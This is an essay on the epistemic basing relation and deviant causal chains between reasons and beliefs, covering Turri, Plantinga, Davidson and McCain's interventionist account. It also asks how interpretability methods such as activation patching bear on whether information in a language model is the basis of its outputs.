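# Deviant causal chains between reasons and beliefs, and their counterparts in neural networks

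## What does it mean to hold a belief for a reason, in a person or a language model?

A rash may be a doctor's reason for believing that a patient has measles. Philosophers call the reason for which someone holds a belief the belief's basis, and they call the connection between the two the basing relation. On most accounts this relation is partly causal, so the rash is the doctor's basis only if it helped to cause the belief. But a reason can also cause a belief by a route that fails to make it the basis, which philosophers call a deviant causal chain. Researchers can now trace some of the internal steps by which information in a language model affects its output, which raises a similar question about whether that information serves as a basis for the output or only helps to cause it.

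### The juror and the coin

*Believing For a Reason* (Turri 2011) describes a juror who has followed a trial closely and has excellent reasons to think the defendant guilty. She disregards them and believes he is guilty because a quarter came up heads (heads for guilty, tails for not guilty). Her belief is true and she has plenty of evidence for it, but she bases it on the coin toss, which shows that the basis of a belief can be a terrible reason.

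Epistemologists distinguish between propositional and doxastic justification. Silva and Oliveira's *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification* traces this distinction to Roderick Firth in 1978. The juror has propositional justification, which means having good reasons for a claim, whether or not one believes it for those reasons, or believes it at all. For example, someone who knows that Simon said he would be home, and that Simon is reliable, has propositional justification for thinking that he is probably home, even if the thought never occurs to them. The juror lacks doxastic justification, which belongs to an actual belief and requires believing the claim on the basis of good reasons, in the right way.

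The words "in the right way" are needed because a belief can be based on good evidence and still be a bad one. *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* (Turri 2010) describes two more jurors, Miss Proper and Miss Improper, who both know that the defendant had a motive, that he had threatened the victim, that eyewitnesses place him at the scene and that his fingerprints were on the weapon. Both base their belief in his guilt on these facts, but Miss Improper thinks the facts make his guilt likely because of a tea-leaf reading. In another of the paper's examples, two men know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play them. Both conclude that the Spurs will win. One uses a valid rule, while the other happens to reach this conclusion by a rule that would license any conclusion from any premises.

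Miss Improper's fault is worth keeping apart from deviance. She uses her evidence, badly. In a deviant chain the evidence causes the belief and is not its basis at all. (Some philosophers would loosen the terminology further. *Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* (2015) challenges the idea that a justified belief must have an appropriate reason as its basis, but the demand remains the orthodox one.)

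### Two arguments for a causal account

Turri argues that the basing relation involves causation, starting from the thought that reasons make a difference to belief. Suppose an onlooker takes the eyewitness testimony to be the juror's reason for believing the defendant guilty, then learns that it had no effect on whether she believed this or how strongly. The onlooker should withdraw the claim that the testimony was her reason.

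He adds that basing is never a brute fact. Butch, a master butcher, can judge the weight of a slab of meat to within a pound by looking at it, and he knows he can. Someone puts a slab on a scale. Butch sees that the scale reads 25 pounds, give or take one, and he can also tell by looking at the slab that it weighs about 25 pounds. He forms his belief about the weight for only one of these reasons, and something must explain why it was that one.

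Causation would account for both points. Causes make a difference to their effects. If we learn that a structural fault made no difference to a bridge's collapse, we stop calling the fault a cause. A causal link is also the kind of further fact that could single out one of Butch's reasons. Turri therefore concludes that something is among a person's reasons for a belief only if it causes or causally sustains the belief.

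This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are. He argues against the non-causal theories then on offer but concedes that a better one could turn up. He admits that he has no argument against the view that basing is simply brute, though he finds it obviously false. It is also unclear how difference-making applies when a person has two reasons and each alone would have been enough, since taking either away leaves the belief in place. He reports no clear intuitions about such cases. This gap matters because people often have more than one sufficient reason for what they believe.

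The other main argument begins from action. Blake-Turner, in *Acting and believing on the basis of reasons* (2022), calls it the argument from normative overdetermination and credits the idea to a 1963 paper by Donald Davidson. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing or believing something, and people usually have several at once. Suppose it is raining, and someone has an umbrella that complements their outfit and would make a decent walking stick. They have three good reasons to take the umbrella, but they might take it purely for the sake of the outfit. Since all three reasons are good and available to them, the quality of the reasons can't settle which one they acted on. According to the argument, only causation can distinguish that reason from the other two.

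Blake-Turner extends the argument to belief with the example of a driver, Chun, who remembers driving a long distance after filling up the car yesterday and believes on that basis that they did. Today Chun notices that the fuel gauge reads half full and takes this, too, to be evidence of a long drive. Chun might now also base the belief on the gauge reading, but might not, and the argument requires only that the second outcome be possible. If it is, a person can have two good reasons for a belief, recognise both as evidence, and hold the belief for only one of them. The rival view, on which basing a belief on a reason amounts to holding the belief and taking the reason to support it, rules this out.

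The argument gives good reason to think that basing a belief on a reason takes more than having the reason and recognising it. Showing that the extra condition is causal takes a further step, and Blake-Turner allows that a dispositional theory might identify the basis without a causal condition. Keith Lehrer's superstitious lawyer is a disputed counterexample to any causal requirement. The lawyer has a sound argument for his client's innocence, but the argument plays no part in causing his belief that the client is innocent. Still, given both arguments, those who reject a causal condition have to explain what singles out Butch's reason or Chun's if causation does not.

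### Producing a belief and sustaining it

A reason may cause a belief to form, or it may causally sustain a belief that already exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* compares the sustaining role to that of a rope that keeps a hanging plant in place. The juror could form her belief because of the coin and, a week later, hold the same belief because of the fingerprints, in which case its basis would have changed.

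A belief can also outlast the reason it was formed for. Most people who believe that tigers are native to Asia have forgotten how they learned it. Their original reason no longer sustains the belief, yet the belief still seems justified. One response is that a forgotten reason can remain the basis of a belief because it produced the belief. Another, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the believer now has a different reason, which is that the claim feels certain and such feelings have proved reliable in the past. Either way, we have to ask what someone's reason is at a particular time, because an answer that is right for when the belief began may be wrong later.

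### Do people think of reasons as difference-makers?

The first causal argument rests on a claim about what is intuitive, and Turri, who made the argument, later tested that claim. *Reasons and Basing in Commonsense Epistemology*, in a draft from November 2018, reports a study of 305 adults in the United States, recruited through an online platform. Each read one of five short stories about a woman named Lauren who reaches a conclusion. In one story, she is a juror who decides that the defendant is innocent, and a grainy photograph seems to place the defendant a mile from the crime. Some readers were told that the photograph made a difference to Lauren's thinking, and others that it made absolutely no difference. They then rated, from 1 to 7, whether her conclusion rested partly on the photograph. On the next screen, they rated from memory whether the photograph had made a difference to her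 thinking.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Story says "no difference" | Story says "a difference" |
|---|---|---|
| The item was part of the basis | 2.54 | 5.78 |
| The item made a difference | 2.58 | 5.82 |

The two ratings were strongly correlated (0.92), and the pattern held across all five stories and regardless of the reader's age or sex.

This large effect is what a causal theorist would hope to see. But the test was an easy one, because the story stated outright whether the photograph made a difference, so the second rating was close to a memory check. More importantly, no story specified *how* the photograph made its difference. It might have upset Lauren so much that she stopped following the prosecution's case, and the data don't show whether readers would then still have counted it as part of her basis. Turri says that the results support the premise without proving it, calls for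 studies that try to separate the two judgments, and adds that common sense does not settle what basing is.

A second experiment in the same paper, with 184 participants, gives some reason to be wary of ordinary judgments about reasons. One group read about a brain in a vat that was fed experiences by scientists through a supercomputer and concluded that there was a fox nearby. These readers tended to count the supercomputer's operations and the scientists' activities among the brain's reasons. Turri suggests that these are reasons *why* the brain reached its conclusion, but not reasons *for which* it did so. "A computer is making it seem to me that there is a fox" would be a foolish reason to believe in the fox, and the brain is mistaken but not foolish. Deviant cases depend on this distinction, and it is unclear whether the participants were drawing it.

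### What happens inside a language model

A language model is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are set by training. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers then revises. It uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again to get the next. The numbers each layer computes are called activations. In ordinary use, these change with the input while the weights stay the same.

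Most current language models are transformers, a design in which each layer has two parts. One part consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and bring in information from the current and earlier positions in the text. The other is a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of these models, writes a layer as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

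$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell})$$

Here $h_{\ell}$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, and $h'_{\ell}$ for their value after the attention heads have added their output but before the MLP has. The plus signs matter because each layer adds to a running total, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it. Information from an early layer can therefore still be available to a late one.

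*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes that each token position has its own residual stream. MLPs work only within a position, so in a single pass a fact stated early in a prompt can affect the next token only through attention heads. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes two sets of highways, one running up through the layers at a single position and one running across positions at a single layer. For questions of deviance, a route is the sequence of internal states along these highways through which one state of the system affects a later one.

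Researchers need terms for what a route through a network carries as well as for the parts it passes through. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) separates components, which are places where computation happens (such as an attention head), from features, which are variables that the activations represent (such as the language of a text, or whether a sentence is about a crime). Researchers usually hypothesize that a feature corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, given by a vector $v$, and that the feature is more strongly present the further the activations point along $v$. Large models can have more such directions than their vectors have entries (Karayalçin et al., 2026, *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*). The directions then cannot all be independent, so changing one feature may disturb others. A label such as "the guilt feature" is therefore a hypothesis about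 what the model uses.

Researchers test such hypotheses by intervening. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activations, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, and see how the output changes. In activation patching, they replace part of a model's activations with those from another input. The target can be as small as a single attention head or MLP neuron, the units *Weight Patching* (2026) operates on.

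We can imagine a case like the juror's for a language model. The model is given a description of a trial, which includes the facts that the defendant's fingerprints were on the weapon and that a coin came up heads, and must output a verdict. It outputs "guilty". A researcher then runs the model on a second prompt, in which the fingerprints were someone else's, and copies the activations at the words about fingerprints into the first run. If the output changes, the information about the fingerprints made a difference. If it doesn't change, but copying in "tails" for "heads" changes it, the model looks much like the juror. This difference-making test has the same limit as the photograph study, since a changed output shows that the information mattered but not whether it mattered in the right way.

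### Does a model have beliefs at all?

Comparing a model with a juror relies on the working assumption that some of the model's internal states or outputs play the part of beliefs, and that some of its internal states encode evidence, meaning information that bears on the question at hand. Philosophers and computer scientists dispute this, especially the part about beliefs. According to *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the answer to whether systems built on these models really have beliefs is usually "no", but whether they reason is a harder question, because the validity of an inference doesn't depend on what its premises are about.

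Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a language model with only pre-training has no beliefs, however good its internal picture of the world may be. Beliefs have to meet a standard of truth, so carrying information or representing the world is not enough. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs. Someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant represents something false without making a mistake, whereas a belief with that content would be defective simply because it was false. Pre-training optimises a model only to predict how text continues, so a state that helps with prediction does what it is supposed to do even if it misrepresents the world.

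Hofweber and colleagues then limit the conclusion. Developers usually train a model further, often on human ratings of its answers, and raters can reward truthfulness. Hofweber and colleagues think this training can make truth a standard for the model's internal states, which then become beliefs. One may doubt this last step, since raters can reward only what looks true to them, and they also reward helpful or concise answers. But if the argument works, the assumption is safer for the chatbots people use than for models that have only been pre-trained.

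Another approach is to ask what standards a state must meet to count as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subject matters, and use, which means that the state must affect what the model does. A state can meet these standards to a greater or lesser degree, so whether it counts as a belief need not have a yes-or-no answer. *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) considers whether models have degrees of confidence and finds it plausible that they do, though the evidence at the time was inconclusive. On this view, models' statements about their own confidence are weak evidence, because training makes them reliable mimics of human language.

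More recent behavioural evidence supports the assumption more strongly. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked a range of models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden enemy in games of Werewolf, and forecasting social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They supposed that a single degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1, lay behind all of a model's responses to a case. They estimated that number from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ordered outputs correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time for highly capable models, but were much less accurate for weaker ones.

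Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for predicting capable models in such settings, and they set aside whether belief is anything more than this kind of predictability. Their result only partly addresses basing, because a model that relied on a patient's kidney function and a model that relied on an irrelevant detail in the record could both be predictable from a single number. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) comes a little closer by varying the evidence. Models showed high confidence and accuracy when given relevant evidence, and low confidence when the evidence was irrelevant. Basing would lead one to expect this sensitivity to evidence, but a deviant causal route could also produce it.

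What can count as the basis of a model's belief depends partly on when the belief forms. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) treats beliefs as forming while the model generates an answer, within a single context, though it acknowledges that one could place their formation in training instead. If the belief forms during the answer, its basis may be something in the prompt. If it dates from training, the model is more like the person who knows about tigers, and the original evidence is nowhere in the current activations.

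*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) claims that the outputs of language models systematically lack proper basing relations, because a model may act correctly while giving a faulty explanation, or diagnose a problem correctly and then fail to fix it. These mismatches are not enough to support the conclusion. A faulty explanation is good evidence that the *stated* reason was not the basis of the action, but some other internal state may have been. Similarly, a person who explains a belief poorly may still hold it for a good reason.

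Claims about deviant routes in language models therefore depend on the assumption that some of a model's states are enough like beliefs. If they are, we can ask whether evidence encoded elsewhere in the model is the basis for those states or merely one of their causes. Someone who rejects this assumption can still ask how encoded evidence reaches an output, but must treat "basis" and "deviant" as analogies.

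## How can a reason cause a belief in the wrong way?

A reason can help cause a belief without being its basis, even if a reason must help cause a belief to be its basis. Plantinga makes this point in *Warrant: The Current Debate* (1993) while explaining how some beliefs rest on others, and the example he gives in a footnote has become the standard one.

### Sylvia, the birds and the lettuce

In Plantinga's example, he suddenly sees Sylvia and forms the belief that he sees her. This rattles him, and he drops his tea, which scalds his leg. He then believes that his leg hurts. The belief about Sylvia helped to cause the belief about his leg, but he doesn't base the second belief on the first.

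Each link in this chain is ordinary. Startled people drop things, and hot tea hurts. The last link is a good example of basing, because he bases his belief that his leg hurts on the pain. Bondy and Carter's *The Basing Relation and the Impossibility of the Debasing Demon* notes that he is disposed to believe that a part of his body hurts when he feels pain there, and that the last link displays this disposition. He has excellent grounds for thinking that his leg hurts, but his belief that he sees Sylvia is not one of them.

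Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* presents Plantinga's example alongside a similar one from John Pollock and Joseph Cruz. A man believes that he is going to be late to class, so he runs on a slippery sidewalk, slips and falls. Lying on his back, he sees birds in the tree above him and comes to believe that there are birds in the tree. The causal chain from his first belief to his last passes outside his mind, through his running and his fall, before returning through his eyesight.

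Turri adds a case with no such detour. Wilt believes that the lettuce has wilted. Because of a random malfunction in his brain, this belief causes him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games this season, with no other mental state in between. Plantinga has his pain and the walker has his view of the birds, but nothing in Turri's description could serve as Wilt's basis for the prediction, so his belief seems to have a cause but no basis.

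In all three cases, the reason has no bearing on the belief. Sylvia's presence is no evidence of a sore leg, and wilted lettuce is no evidence about football. A causal theory could rule out these cases by requiring the reason to be relevant to the belief, but examples from the theory of action show that this requirement isn't enough.

### The climber and the two emails

Donald Davidson held that people act for reasons when suitable beliefs and desires cause what they do. In "Freedom to Act", a 1973 essay reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001), he explains why he could not turn this view into a complete definition of intentional action.

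Davidson begins with an example of Daniel Bennett's. A man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man wanted to kill him and his attempt caused the death, but it is doubtful that he killed him intentionally. David Armstrong proposed that an action is intentional only if events roughly follow the steps in the agent's practical reasoning. The man expected the gun to fire and the bullet to hit his victim, and his plan didn't involve pigs. Davidson isn't sure whether this solution works, but he thinks it doesn't solve a harder problem, which is that a causal chain can also go wrong inside the agent, before he acts.

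Davidson's climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows he could do so by loosening his hold. This want and this belief so unnerve him that he loosens his hold, although he never chose to and did not do it intentionally. As *On deviant causal chains* notes, the climber's beliefs and desires both rationalise what he does and cause it, so a simple causal theory counts it as an intentional action.

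Davidson thinks it would not solve the problem to require that the climber's want and belief first produce a further want, to loosen his hold, which then causes him to loosen it. We would still have to say how the first want and the belief produced the second want, and how the second want moved his hand. Either step could go wrong in the same way. Davidson continued to hold that reasons are causes, but he despaired of spelling out how they must cause actions.

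According to the philosopher Bill Brewer, the climber lets go because she has this belief and desire, but it makes no causal difference that they give her a reason to let go. This is appealing but may not be quite right. The climber presumably loses her nerve *because* she realises that letting go would get her what she wants, and a thought that gave her no reason to drop her partner might not have shaken her. If so, the reason-giving relation does affect what happens, and we still need to know what counts as affecting it in the right way.

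Blake-Turner compares two cases that differ mainly in how a reason leads to an action. Aidan gets an irritating email at the end of a hostile exchange. He drafts a scathing reply and sends it because it will feel so good to let them have it. Diana gets a similar email and drafts a similar reply, but only for the catharsis of writing it. With the cursor over the send button, she considers how good it would feel to let them have it, and her finger trembles with excitement and clicks. Both have the same reason to send the email, and in both cases thinking about that reason causes them to send it, but only Aidan sends it *for* that reason. If someone asked Diana why she sent it, she would have to say that she didn't mean to.

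Deviant causal chains can also produce beliefs. Ye imagines someone who believes that all humans are mortal but doesn't see the connection between this and their own mortality. A glitch in the brain then makes the general belief cause the belief "I am mortal". The general belief is excellent evidence for the particular one, and it caused it, but the person hasn't inferred anything.

In another of Ye's examples, someone thinks that the room is hot and that this supports the claim that they are perspiring. These thoughts excite them, the excitement makes them perspire, and they come to believe that they are perspiring. The heat has caused the belief, and they recognise that it is relevant, but Ye judges that they don't hold the belief on the basis of the heat.

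### What goes wrong on the way

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists brain glitches, wandering thoughts, wishful thinking and strong emotions among the things that can make a chain deviant, and says this variety is why the problem is so hard. We can sort the cases about belief by four overlapping features.

| Case | Leaves the head | Runs through emotion | Depends on a breakdown | New evidence becomes the basis |
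|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sylvia and the tea | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, the pain |
| The late walker | Yes | No | No | Yes, the sight of the birds |
| Wilt and the lettuce | No | No | Yes | No |
| "I am mortal" | No | No | Yes | No |
| The hot room | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, presumably the feel of the sweat |

No column has a "yes" in every row, so none of these features is necessary for deviance. Probably none of them is sufficient either.

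Some philosophers have suggested that a causal chain is deviant when part of it falls outside the thinker's cognitive system. Ye replies that this excludes too much. When someone infers one thing from another, the first belief may make some neurons fire before the second belief forms, and these firings are physical events, not thoughts. If every step had to be mental, ordinary inference might count as deviant. Restricting the rule to events outside the skull may not solve the problem. Someone who multiplies 23 by 48 on paper writes down intermediate results and reads them back, and it would be odd to say that their answer therefore can't be based on those results.

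Emotion has a similar problem. Diana's excitement moves her finger, but Aidan is presumably just as excited, and he sends his email for a reason. An action can involve emotion and still be done for a reason, so Diana's case must go wrong in how her excitement produces the click.

Defining deviance as a breakdown seems more promising, and it fits Wilt's case, where it is natural to say that his brain has gone wrong. It doesn't fit the Sylvia case, where nothing breaks down and the nerves that carry the pain work as they should. The definition may also be circular. Ye argues that nothing about a stream of brain activity considered by itself makes it a glitch. If so, we can't use "glitch" to define deviance unless we can already tell which connections between beliefs are in order.

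A causal chain can be improbable without involving a breakdown. Turri gives the example of a rock that falls from a precipice, bounces along a very unlikely path and cracks a windshield. He thinks this isn't deviant because deviance arises only where we can evaluate how an agent or system performs, and we don't evaluate rocks in this way.

The beliefs about the leg and the birds are so good because the original reason puts the person in a position to feel or see something new, and they base the belief on that. But a reason that leads to new evidence may also be part of the basis itself. Suppose a rash leads a doctor to order a blood test, and the test comes back positive for measles. The rash has helped to cause the diagnosis by producing new evidence, much as the walker's hurry produced his view of the birds. If the doctor also treats the rash as a sign of measles, then it is part of the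 basis too. One reason can therefore cause a belief by several routes, and we should apply the term "deviant" to the route rather than the reason.

### Bad reasons, idle reasons and luck

Deviance is different from believing for a bad reason, though the two are easy to confuse. Ye describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have both done exceptionally well in their papers and exams and so have strong evidence that they will get an A. Anna believes she will get an A on the basis of that evidence. Barry believes he will because he hopes so. On the natural reading, Barry's hope is his basis, and a poor one, like the coin in the juror's case, so the defect in his belief is in what he relies on. When someone's premise produces the right conclusion through a brain glitch, the premise is good but they don't rely on it.

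Wishful thinking can involve deviance too, which may be why the encyclopedia lists it. Suppose Barry's high marks raise his hopes, and his hopes then cause his belief. The marks have caused the belief by a deviant route, while the hope is its basis. Whether a hope can be a basis is disputable. Bondy and Carter treat wishful thinking and blind guesses as bad bases, but Ye denies that anyone can base a belief on a wish while thinking the wish is irrelevant to whether the belief is true. On Ye's view, the wish would merely cause such a person's belief.

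A reason can also fail to be a basis for a belief because it is idle, meaning that it has no effect on the belief. Barry's marks are idle in the original version of his case, and so is the trial evidence for the juror who trusts her coin. Both people have propositional justification without doxastic justification, and *Recent Work On The Basing Relation* (Korcz 1997) calls beliefs like theirs merely justifiable. Removing an idle reason would leave the belief unchanged. Plantinga's belief about Sylvia does make a difference, because without it he would not have dropped the cup. A test that checks only whether a reason made a difference will therefore rule out idle reasons but not deviant ones.

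A belief can be true by luck without involving a deviant causal chain. If someone reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago, their belief is true by luck, but it is clearly based on what the clock shows. Epistemologists call justified beliefs that are true by luck Gettier cases, after a 1963 paper by Edmund Gettier. Plantinga's belief about his leg involves a deviant chain but isn't true by luck, since he feels the pain and would not have formed the belief without it.

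The dispute over Lehrer's superstitious lawyer shows how easy it is to confuse the two questions. Korcz reports Robert Audi's objection that the lawyer isn't justified in believing that his client is innocent, partly because he would have believed the opposite if the cards had indicated guilt. Audi thinks that if good evidence justifies a belief, it can't be just luck that the person didn't believe something false instead. Korcz answers that the cards might be completely reliable, and that the lawyer might know this. If so, his true belief isn't a matter of luck, but we still have to ask whether he bases it on his complicated argument.

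Turri does see a similarity between luck and deviance. In both, a person's abilities can play some part in producing a result without the result being due to them in the right way. Bondy and Carter instead compare the requirement that a reason cause a belief "non-deviantly" to the definition of knowledge as "non-accidentally true belief". The definition doesn't explain what knowledge is, and they find the requirement unhelpful for the same reason, since it states a condition that an account of basing needs to explain but doesn't explain it.

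### Why counterfactual dependence is not enough

One belief depends counterfactually on another if the person would not have formed the first without the second. This dependence might seem to identify a person's reasons. Bondy and Carter remark that we presumably wouldn't hold our beliefs if we didn't have our reasons for them.

In one of Plantinga's examples of genuine basing, a friend tells him that Paul was either at the party or at the bar, and the bartender tells him that Paul wasn't at the bar. He concludes that Paul was at the party. He would not have drawn this conclusion if he had not believed the bartender, just as, in the Sylvia case, he would not have come to believe that his leg hurt if he had not believed that he saw Sylvia. The dependence is the same in both cases, but only the belief that Paul wasn't at the bar is a basis for the later belief.

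One belief can depend on another even without a strange chain of events. Plantinga suggests that perhaps nobody could have the concept of 14 without believing that 14 is greater than 1. In that case, nobody could believe that 12 + 2 = 14 without also believing that 14 is greater than 1. But it wouldn't follow that anyone believes the sum on the basis of the inequality, because believing the inequality would be a condition of having the thought that 12 + 2 = 14, not a reason for thinking it true.

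Turri says that when he argues that reasons make a difference to belief, he means something stronger than this kind of dependence. In a trivial sense everything makes a difference to everything else, because if some distant star had not existed, a person's belief would have lacked the property of existing alongside that star. He finds it hard to say exactly why this sort of difference doesn't matter. Even if we could exclude it, the Sylvia case would remain, because the difference between a dry leg and a scalded one is not trivial.

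Dependence fails in the other direction too, since a belief with two sufficient reasons may be based on both without depending on either.

One partial test is to ask what would have happened if the reason had been different, rather than absent. If the bartender had said that Paul was at the bar all evening, Plantinga would presumably not have placed him at the party. If someone equally startling had walked in instead of Sylvia, Plantinga's leg would still have hurt. A conclusion usually changes with the content of its premises, whereas the belief about the leg changes only with the shock. But this test can't be the whole answer, because a belief may vary with the content of another without being based on it. Ye's runner, for example, believes that he is running whenever he believes that he is late.

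Philosophers have therefore looked for a further condition on how the reason causes the belief. Kevin McCain requires the reason to cause the belief directly. Turri requires the causation to manifest one of the thinker's cognitive traits. Ye requires the reason to cause the belief because the thinker believes that the reason supports the belief.

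## Is it enough to require that the reason cause the belief directly?

In the Sylvia case, the first belief causes the last only through shaken nerves, a dropped cup and a scald. An obvious fix is to require that a reason cause a belief with nothing in between. Turri tries several versions of this requirement and abandons it, while McCain defends a much more careful version.

### Proximate causes

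The simplest version identifies the basis of a belief with its proximate cause, the last event in the chain before the belief. This excludes seeing Sylvia, because the pain comes later in the chain, and it also excludes the walker's belief that he is late. But it may exclude almost everything else too, because events in the brain probably come between an experience and a belief, just as they do between the steps of an inference. Seeing a tree would then not be the proximate cause of believing that there is a tree, although it is surely the person's reason.

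Turri next considers requiring that the reason be the proximate *mental* cause of the belief, the last mental state before it. This version allows neurons to fire between an experience and the belief it causes, and it still excludes Sylvia's case, since the pain that comes in between is a mental state. Wilt's case is a counterexample, since no mental state comes between his belief about the lettuce and his football prediction. Some philosophers also object because they think basing is transitive, so that if one belief is a basis for a second, and the second for a third, the first is a basis for the third. The requirement rules this out, since only the last step in a chain of reasoning is a proximate cause of the conclusion.

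One could restore transitivity by accepting any reason that leads to the belief through a chain of mental states, each the proximate mental cause of the next. Turri rejects this because Wilt's chain, which has a single link, still passes. More seriously, this proposal seems to bring back the result that the requirement was meant to avoid. If physical events are allowed to come between one mental state and the next, as they must be in perception, then Plantinga's nervousness is the proximate mental cause of his pain, with only the spilled tea in between. His belief about Sylvia would again be a reason for believing that his leg hurts.

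### McCain's three conditions

In *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, McCain (2011) relies on James Woodward's theory of causation. Roughly, X causes Y if, in at least some circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y or its probability in a regular way. An intervention is an idealised experimental manipulation that alone sets the value of X, overriding X's usual causes, and affects Y only through X.

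The causes and effects in this theory are variables. In the simplest models, a variable is 1 if a state or event is present and 0 if it is absent, though McCain also allows finer scales, such as how vivid an experience is. He needs two notions of cause:

- X is a *direct cause* of Y, relative to a set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while further interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed at some value.
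- X is an *actual cause* of Y if X's having the value it has makes a difference to Y's having the value it has. To test this, we take a path of direct causes from X to Y, set the direct causes of Y that are off this path to values that would leave Y as it is, and see whether changing X would then change Y.

McCain uses a fire to illustrate the difference between actual and direct causes. An agent plants an incendiary device, which malfunctions, but a short circuit in the wiring produces a spark that sets the room on fire. The short circuit is an actual cause of the fire, but an indirect one, because it works only through the spark. The device counts as a direct cause because it could have started a fire without the spark, but it is not an actual cause because it played no part in this fire.

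According to McCain, a person's belief that p is based on her reasons R at a given time if and only if, at that time:

1. each reason in R is a direct cause of her believing that p;
2. each reason in R is an actual cause of her believing that p; and
3. if interventions set all the other direct causes of her belief to 0 and kept every reason in R at its actual value, she would still believe that p.

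Here R is a set of mental states that justify p. Her reasons must cause the belief with nothing in between in the model, they must have made a difference this time, and together they must be strong enough to support the belief without help from other direct causes. McCain uses conditions 1 and 2 alone to define basing in general, which includes basing a belief on bad reasons. He adds condition 3 for doxastic justification, which also depends on how much the good reasons contribute to the belief.

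These conditions answer a question Turri left open, about beliefs with two sufficient causes. Suppose Sally has good evidence for p and also badly wants p to be true, and either alone would have made her believe it. McCain's test lets us first remove the wish, because the evidence would sustain the belief without it. If we then remove the evidence, the belief goes too. The evidence is therefore an actual cause, and it also meets condition 3. It would have failed that condition if it could not have produced the belief without the wish.

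Condition 1 does the most to rule out deviant causal chains. In another of McCain's examples, Sally's reasons for p make her think about how much she likes butterflies, and this thought makes her believe that p. Her reasons may be excellent, but they don't cause her belief directly, so she doesn't base it on them.

### The Sylvia case as a causal model

We can represent the Sylvia case with five variables. Let $S$ be Plantinga's belief that he sees Sylvia, $N$ his nervousness, $T$ the spilled tea, $P$ the pain and $L$ his belief that his leg hurts. Each variable after the first copies the one before it:

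$$N = S, \qquad T = N, \qquad P = T, \qquad L = P$$

He believes that he sees Sylvia, so $S = 1$ and all the other variables are 1 as well. If we set $S$ to 0 and don't intervene on the other variables, they all become 0. The belief about Sylvia is therefore an actual cause of the belief about the leg.

To test whether the belief about Sylvia is a direct cause, we hold $N$, $T$ and $P$ fixed and change $S$. Since $L$ copies $P$, changing $S$ makes no difference to $L$, whatever values we hold the other three at. The belief about Sylvia is therefore not a direct cause, so by condition 1 it is not a basis. The pain is a direct cause, because if we hold $S$, $N$ and $T$ at 1 and set $P$ to 0, $L$ falls to 0.

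This is the result we wanted, but it depends on which variables are in the model. If we delete the middle three, the only equation left is $L = S$. With no other variables to hold fixed, changing $S$ changes $L$, so the belief about Sylvia is now a direct cause of the belief about the leg. We could also add a variable, $K$, for a neural event between the pain and the belief.

| Variables in the model | Direct cause of the belief about the leg |
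|---|---|
| $S, N, T, P, K, L$ | The neural event |
| $S, N, T, P, L$ | The pain |
| $S, N, T, L$ | The spilled tea |
| $S, N, L$ | The nervousness |
| $S, L$ | The belief about Sylvia |

The story is the same in every row. In the first row, not even the pain meets McCain's general definition of a basis, but in the last row the belief about Sylvia does.

### Which variables belong in the model?

In *Interventionism Defended*, McCain (2015) accepts that directness is relative in this way, and defends Woodward's theory against Michael Strevens's objection that it makes causation depend on the investigator's perspective. The dispute is about contributing causes, which act along a path of one or more direct causes. For Woodward, X is a contributing cause of Y, without qualification, if a model correctly represents it as one relative to at least one set of variables. McCain argues that this works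 because adding variables to a model never turns a contributing cause into something else.

The same solution would not work for direct causes, because a direct cause can become indirect when a variable is added between it and its effect. The belief about Sylvia would qualify if a cause only had to be direct relative to some set of variables. If it had to be direct relative to every set, almost nothing would qualify, since McCain himself finds it plausible that any two causally related variables have intermediate links between them, except perhaps in fundamental physics.

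McCain therefore needs a rule for choosing the variables. Woodward says the choice depends on the purpose of the inquiry, and McCain thinks this makes it easy for basing. Since we want to know what a belief is based on, the set should contain variables that can justify or defeat a belief, which are mostly mental states such as beliefs, perceptual states and desires. This rule is sensible for the Sylvia case, because pain is the main thing that could justify believing that one's leg hurts, and the rule requires the set to include it.

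The rule is less clear in other cases. Sally's thought about butterflies has no bearing on p, but the model has to include it, because otherwise her reasons would count as direct causes of her belief. McCain also includes any other factor that might plausibly influence the belief, such as wishful thinking or a ray from Alpha Centauri that acts on it directly. His verdicts seem to fit best with a policy of including every mental state between the reason and the belief but leaving out the physical events. This policy is principled enough, but it makes a direct cause very similar to the proximate mental cause that Turri rejected.

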